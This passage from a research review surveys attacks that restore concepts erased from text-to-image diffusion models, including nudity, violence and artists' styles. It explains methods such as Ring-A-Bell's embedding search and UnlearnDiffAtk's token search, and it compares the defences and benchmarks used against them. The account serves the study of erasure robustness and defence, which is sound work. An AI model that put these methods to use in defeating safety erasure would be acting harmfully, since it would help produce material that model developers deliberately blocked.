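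Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on ESD. For Van Gogh's style, "top-1" means that a classifier with 129 styles ranked Van Gogh first, and "top-3" means that it ranked him among the first three.

| Concept erased with ESD | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Van Gogh's style (top-1) | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style (top-3) | 16% | 78% | 76% |
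| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

Compared with no attack, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate for nudity by about 56 percentage points but the rate for garbage trucks by only 22. Forget-Me-Not's rate for nudity reached 97.89% under attack, but it was already 88.03% without one, so the method had erased very little. Zhang and colleagues' UCE model also produced Van Gogh's style for 62% of prompts without an attack, and for 94% with UnlearnDiffAtk.

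### Attacking without the erased model

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, first derived an objective much like P4D's. They asked when the original and erased models would be equally likely to produce the same sequence of noisy images. Each denoising step samples from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model's noise prediction, so the difference between the two models reduces to the squared difference between their predictions. But calculating this requires the weights of both models, and the models must be similar enough for their predictions to be comparable.

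Ring-A-Bell avoids this by working only with a text encoder. Hsu and colleagues collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh's style, one prompt in each pair describes a landscape, and the other describes the same landscape in Van Gogh's style. If $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ the prompt with the concept and $P_i$ the prompt without it, the average difference represents the concept:

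$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i)\big]$$

The landscapes largely cancel out, which leaves what all the pairs have in common. Ring-A-Bell then adds a multiple $\eta$ of this vector to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$, and searches for real words $P'$ with a similar embedding:

$$\min_{P'} \; \lVert f(P') - (f(P) + \eta\,\hat{c})\rVert^2$$

This formula doesn't include the image generator, so an attacker can prepare the prompts in advance and try them on any model with a similar text encoder. This is possible partly because ESD and most other erasure methods leave the text encoder unchanged. The same words still produce the same embeddings, and the altered denoising network has to detect the concept in them.

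The main test used 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. Against ESD, the original prompts succeeded 12.63% of the time for nudity and 42.4% for violence. The attack raised these rates to 35.79% and 54%. When Hsu and colleagues made three versions of each prompt and counted a success if any version worked, the rates were 55.79% and 86%.

However, Ring-A-Bell had a similar effect on the unerased model, where nudity rose from 52.63% to 93.68%. Part of the increase must therefore come from prompts that express the concept more strongly, not from weak erasure. ESD under attack still produced less nudity than the unerased model did without an attack. The model made with concept ablation produced nudity for 58.95% of the original prompts, more than the unerased model, so there was no erasure to undo. Hsu and colleagues note that concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not did not effectively remove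 nudity or violence.

For styles and objects, they show example pictures in which Van Gogh's style and cars return. In a later comparison by Yook and colleagues, which Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *ReLAPSe*, Ring-A-Bell did worse against ESD than unmodified prompts. It succeeded with none of the Van Gogh prompts and 2% of the church prompts, while the unmodified prompts succeeded in 2% and 14% of cases. In the same comparison, P4D's success rate for nudity was 29.5%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 69.71%. An attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

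### From recovery to persistence

Pham and colleagues concluded that the erased concepts "still persist, albeit remapped to new embeddings". This conclusion depends on two premises, that some input makes the erased model produce the concept and that this input could not have supplied the concept itself. If both are true, the weights must still have held the concept.

The experiments support the first premise, apart from the classifiers' mistakes. The second is more doubtful for Concept Inversion, because it fits a vector of 768 numbers to pictures of the concept, and those numbers could encode some of what the pictures show. Participants rated the attacked models' images as closer to the artists' real work than the original model's images, which suggests that the learned vector held something the artist's name did not convey.

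Three to five tokens can hold far less information. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so five tokens can carry at most 78 bits, about as much as ten characters of plain text. That is not enough to describe Van Gogh's brushwork to a model that was not trained on it.

A short prompt could still supply a concept by naming parts that the model knows. For example, a model that had never seen a zebra might draw something close to one if asked for a striped horse. UnlearnDiffAtk seems unlikely to work this way, because the added tokens in the examples that Kolton and colleagues print are mostly meaningless fragments, and the prompt they are added to already describes the target. The tokens probably disrupt the erasure, so that the rest of the prompt takes effect again.

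Pham and colleagues tested the second premise by checking whether Textual Inversion can produce concepts that a model has never learned. They first used it to try to generate four film characters with the original Stable Diffusion. A search of the training data had found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Textual Inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters.

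For the second control, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, which gave them full control over the training data. One model was trained on all ten digits and the other on every digit except zero. Textual Inversion again worked much worse for zeros on the model trained without them.

These controls make it unlikely that the learned word supplied everything, but "much worse" does not mean Textual Inversion failed completely. Pham and colleagues show the outcome in sample pictures, so there is no baseline to subtract from a figure such as ESD's 60.1%. A model of handwritten digits is also far simpler than Stable Diffusion. A closer test would train two large generators, one with and one without the concept, attack both, and score the results with the same classifier.

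Pham and colleagues also found that words learned on erased models produced Van Gogh's style in the original model. They took this as evidence that erasure works like an input filter, blocking the usual wording but not other inputs that can produce the concept. This interpretation fits ESD's training, which sets a new target only for predictions made with the concept's own prompt. But a learned word whose vector carried part of the style might also work in both models, so the result does not show whether the second premise is true.

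A failed attack is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Negative prompts do not change the weights, so the concept is still there, yet the basic form of Concept Inversion failed against them. It worked only after Pham and colleagues included the negative prompt's steering in the objective. Similarly, for some safety mechanisms, Chin and colleagues found working prompts more easily when they switched the mechanism off during the search, and the prompts still worked after they switched it back on.

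### Attacks since December 2025

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that use text prompts, learned embeddings, or starting noise computed from a picture of the target. When the attacker had access to the weights and left the prompt empty, the starting noise brought the concept back in more than 90% of images for ESD, UCE and Receler, though such noise itself preserves information about the picture.

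Kolton and colleagues trained a language model to write adversarial prompts, rewarding it when a prompt helped the diffusion model denoise an image of the erased concept. Their attack succeeded against ESD for 82% of garbage-truck prompts, compared with 24% for UnlearnDiffAtk, but they counted a prompt as successful if any of several attempts worked.

In *TINA* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues left the prompt empty and searched for starting noise from which an erased model would redraw a given picture. They took this as proof that the model's visual knowledge persists. In *TINA+* (2026), they reported that such a search can make even a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, rebuild the picture. They added a constraint to suppress these false recoveries and still recovered erased concepts in tests covering twelve erasure methods.

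## Whether erased concepts are removed or avoided, and what erasure damages

No single attack can show whether a concept is gone, because a successful input may have supplied part of the concept and a failed search may have been too weak. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies several kinds of test to the same erased models, and also measures how well each model still draws other things.

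### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues describe avoidance as an edit that changes only how the prompt guides generation, and removal as an edit that makes images of the concept improbable regardless of the prompt. After removal, the prompt may still guide the model towards the concept, but the model draws something similar instead. If a model has only learned avoidance, a different kind of input should bring the concept back, though no finite set of such tests can prove removal.

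The researchers erased ten object classes and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested RECE, which repeatedly edits the model to block embeddings that still produce the concept. Three of the methods are more aggressive. Gradient ascent makes the target less likely by training the model to increase its error on it, much as Kumari and colleagues had tried before they turned to anchors. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw the target more often, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that restore the concept and then trains the model to resist them.

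The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in each test. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that the model should have kept. The unedited model drew the target concept recognisably in 78% of images.

| Method | By name | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Half-finished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
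| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the concept. Their results differ under Textual Inversion, the technique behind Concept Inversion, which learns a new word for the concept. Prompts using the learned word brought the concept back in 65.9% of images for ESD-x, 6.3% for STEREO and 0.6% for gradient ascent. But the methods that resisted best also did the most damage. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 71.3% for ESD-x, 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. Some of the resistance may therefore come from the models generating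 all images less well, but this can't fully explain it, because the model trained with gradient ascent still generated about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably.

RECE's results show why testing erasure with one attack is not enough. RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk about as well as gradient ascent did, but the learned word restored the erased concept in 58.2% of images.

### Probes that do not search for a prompt

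In the partial-generation test, the original model starts a picture of the target concept and the erased model finishes it. The table gives the results when the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. When it ran only the first five, the concept still appeared in 42.7% of images for UCE and 3.2% for STEREO.

These inputs supply part of the image. Early steps settle much of the layout, so a model might finish a rough church with little knowledge of churches. But when the gradient ascent model received the same kind of half-finished pictures, it turned only 3.2% of them into the target. The pictures were therefore not enough on their own, and knowledge that the edit left in the weights probably contributed much to UCE's 62.1%. STEREO is harder to classify because it resisted both prompt searches, but its rate rose to 21.2% when the original model did ten steps.

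In the inpainting test, the erased model fills in a blanked-out region of a picture of the target concept. A classifier recognised the concept in 77.7% of the unedited model's pictures and 61.7% after erasure by gradient ascent. However, the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the researchers supplied, so these high rates are weak evidence of what the erased model can generate. The researchers also scored how closely the filled region alone matched the concept's name. The score was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

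The noise test avoids this problem, since it supplies neither a picture nor a learned word. It adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the model can reach images it would otherwise have missed. Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the image most similar to the target, so the rates in the table are higher than a single attempt would give. They also tried a standard sampling procedure that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, which a user could choose without intending an attack. It brought the concept back in 13.0% of cases for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x.

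Finally, they looked at what the models generated in place of the target. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD produced varied images, as if the prompt were empty. This fits the two mechanisms but is weak evidence for them, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement, as concept ablation is designed to do.

### Measuring the damage with UnlearnCanvas

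Lu and colleagues' retention score covers only a few concepts. For a broader test, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, collected 20 photographs for each of 20 object classes and used an image-editing service to redraw every photograph in 60 styles, so each picture has a style label and an object label. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection, trained a classifier on the same labels, and then erased styles and objects from the fine-tuned model.

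The artificial styles make scoring more reliable. The classifier correctly identified the style of 98% of the fine-tuned model's images, whereas a similar classifier was right for only 56.7% of images from a generator trained on real paintings. But a style a model recently learned from uniform examples may not behave like Van Gogh's, which Stable Diffusion learned from many different web pictures.

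The benchmark gives each method three scores. The erasure score is the share of images generated from prompts for the target that the classifier does not label as the target. In-domain retention is accuracy on other concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after a style is erased. Cross-domain retention is accuracy on the other kind, which would be objects in that example. The table includes SalUn, which changes only the weights that most influence the target and trains the model to draw a different, randomly chosen concept.

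| Method | Style erasure | Other styles | Objects | Object erasure | Other objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

ESD and UCE erased styles equally well, but UCE did far more damage to everything else. Concept ablation preserved most other concepts but often failed to erase the target. SalUn had the most even results of the four.

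An unrecognisable image counts as a successful erasure, which inflates ESD's erasure score. After ESD erased an object, the model often drew pictures with no identifiable object, and the classifier mostly labelled them "Sea" or "Trees". ESD had trouble erasing "Sea" because its replacement pictures still looked like waves. SalUn's replacements fell into 11 object classes and kept more of the requested style. A user would probably prefer SalUn's results for objects, although its erasure score is lower.

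Zhang and colleagues conclude that cross-domain retention is harder than in-domain retention. Their results support this in 14 of 18 comparisons (nine methods, each tested on erasing styles and objects). The exceptions include SalUn on both styles and objects, and ESD on styles. When either method erased a style, objects survived better than other styles. The two scores are hard to compare directly because telling 60 styles apart is a different task from telling 20 objects apart.

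Under UnlearnDiffAtk, every method's erasure score fell below 60%, and UCE's fell from over 90% to below 50%.

The methods also struggled to erase a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping other Van Gogh pictures and dogs in other styles. ESD erased the combination in 91.4% of images, but it in effect erased both the style and the object, as accuracy fell to 4.9% for other objects in the same style and 14.7% for the same object in other styles. SalUn kept accuracy at 62.5% and 70.9% in those two cases, but erased the combination in only 42.2% of images.

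No method came first on every measure. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (2025), which uses 33 concepts and six criteria, led to the same conclusion.

### Whether robustness must cost retention

In Lu and colleagues' results, the methods that resist attacks best also damage the model most. This may be because stronger erasure unavoidably affects neighbouring concepts, or because the methods did too little to protect them.

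AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tests the second possibility. It alternates between searching for an adversarial prompt $c'$ that defeats the current model and training the model to resist it. The training minimises

$$L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p,t)\rVert^2$$

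The first term applies ESD's training target to the adversarial prompt. The second keeps predictions for ordinary prompts $p$, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, close to the original model's. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two.

The researchers built up the method in steps, so we can see where the damage arises. The results below are for nudity and use UnlearnDiffAtk to measure the attack success rate.

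| Version | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | Denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the denoising network, protecting ordinary prompts removed much of the robustness. The text encoder allowed a much better compromise, though a score for how well images match their prompts still fell from 0.311 to 0.290. For Van Gogh's style, attack success fell from 36% with ESD to 2%, while FID was 16.96, close to the original model's.

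This robustness holds mainly against attacks that use real words. When the attacker used learned embeddings, the success rate rose to 39.44% for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh's style, and ranged from 24% to 48% across six concepts. As with Concept Inversion in general, the embeddings themselves may have supplied some of the recovered content.

HiRM, from February 2026, also edits the text encoder. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the encoder's first block but define the goal at its last block, where the vectors represent the meaning of the whole prompt. If $h_i$ is the encoder's final vector at position $i$ for the target, and $s_i$ is the corresponding vector for an anchor, one version of the method minimises

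$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-s_i\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of positions in the prompt. This resembles concept ablation, but the anchor replaces the target before any drawing begins.

In two of Lu and colleagues' probes, the erased concept returned in 9.4% of HiRM's images after five steps of partial generation and in 7.0% with extra noise. HiRM also kept 81.1% accuracy on unrelated concepts. This combination of low recovery and high retention is much better than STEREO's or gradient ascent's. However, Lee and colleagues copied the rival methods' figures from the earlier study, and HiRM's retention score is higher than the 78% that the unedited model scored on the target concepts in that study, so differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the advantage. Lee and colleagues also did not run Textual Inversion in this comparison, although that test exposed the weaknesses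 of UCE and ESD-x most clearly.

HiRM and the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn leave the denoising network unchanged, so someone with the weights can restore the original text encoder and generate the concept as before. Both methods therefore avoid the concept rather than remove it, however well they do on the probes. Retention is also easier because the network that generates the image hasn't changed.

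Methods that edit the denoising network give a fairer test of the trade-off. In October 2026, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* compared several of these methods on erasing nudity. The last column gives CMMD, which measures the distance between the original and erased models' images for the same prompts unrelated to nudity. Lower is better. DUO trains the model with preference optimisation, which rewards it for favouring some outputs over others.

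| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push-Pull | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

STEREO was again the most robust against prompts and did by far the most damage. But more robustness does not always mean more damage, since DUO resisted both attacks better than ESD and changed unrelated images less. Push-Pull had the best retention and resisted Concept Inversion's learned words fairly well, but UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses real words, still defeated it 83% of the time. This is surprising because Concept Inversion can use vectors that no real word has. One likely reason is that Concept Inversion learns one word to use in many prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk searches separately for each prompt.

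Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report an even better compromise in *AEGIS*. Their method searches for an embedding near the centre of a group of related ideas, such as "nudity", "naked" and "erotic", and trains the denoising network away from it. A second component keeps the weights close to their original values when this conflicts with the erasure. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8.45% of cases against their method, compared with 14.08% against STEREO. Their method's FID was 17.43, compared with 18.27 for STEREO.

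In that comparison, STEREO's FID was almost the same as ESD's (18.18), but in the October study its CMMD was ten times ESD's. The size of the trade-off therefore depends partly on how researchers measure retention. *AEGIS* compared only methods that train the denoising network, so it used the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, which had an attack success rate of 64.79%.

### Results on newer generators

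Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. FLUX.1, a newer generator, has a different denoising network and two text encoders. One encoder is of the same type as Stable Diffusion's, so Lee and colleagues could insert the one they had edited with HiRM without further training. This reduced the success rate of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity from 88.42% to 37.89%, while concept ablation, retrained for FLUX.1, reduced it to 11.58%. The second text encoder, which HiRM doesn't edit, may still pass some of the concept to the denoising network. Adding HiRM to ESD reduced ESD's rate from 41.05% to 12.63%.

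The October comparison included a small test on FLUX.1 with Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. ESD erased all three but had a CMMD of 1,511.69. UCE caused less change (268.42) but left the targets recognisable in 33% of images. Push-Pull reduced recognition to 1% with a CMMD of 239.61. Three concepts are too few to rank the methods, but ESD and UCE again failed in different ways.

### After the model is released

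People often fine-tune downloaded models on their own pictures, which can unintentionally bring back an erased concept. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) among the studies that found erased concepts resurfacing, including after harmless fine-tuning. It also cites *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025) as an example of recovery through fine-tuning.

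If the new pictures are unrelated to the target, they cannot have supplied it. Its return is therefore stronger evidence of avoidance than its recovery through a learned word fitted to pictures of the target.

*UnlearnCanvas* reports a similar result from erasing six styles one after another. Styles erased earlier began to return as others were erased, although nobody was trying to restore them. Retention also suffered, with UCE's average score falling from 81.42% to 29.38% after the second request. A company that receives removal requests over several months would therefore have to retest earlier erasures after each new one.

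Erasure can also reveal what a company wanted to hide. Deng and colleagues assume that someone has the edited weights, the public original and a list of candidate words, but does not know which concepts the company erased or by what method. Their tool, TRACER, subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. If $\Delta W$ is the difference for one matrix and $x$ is the vector that a word sends into it, then

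$$\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = x^T(\Delta W^T\Delta W)x$$

measures how much the edit changed the matrix's response to that word. TRACER rescales and combines these measurements across layers, and adjusts the word vectors so that features common to many words count for less. It then picks the word that best explains the edit, looks for another that explains what is left, and stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

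On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects in 94% to 100% of models, depending on the erasure method and the number of objects. The twelve erasure methods included AdvUnlearn and STEREO. Accuracy was also 94% to 100% on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and 90% to 100% on two video generators. TRACER's search takes seconds and generates no images.

TRACER shows someone with the original model which concepts a company chose to erase. It doesn't give them a new ability to generate those concepts, because the original model can already do that. But if a company erased a few private individuals at their request, comparing the original and edited weights could reveal who had asked.
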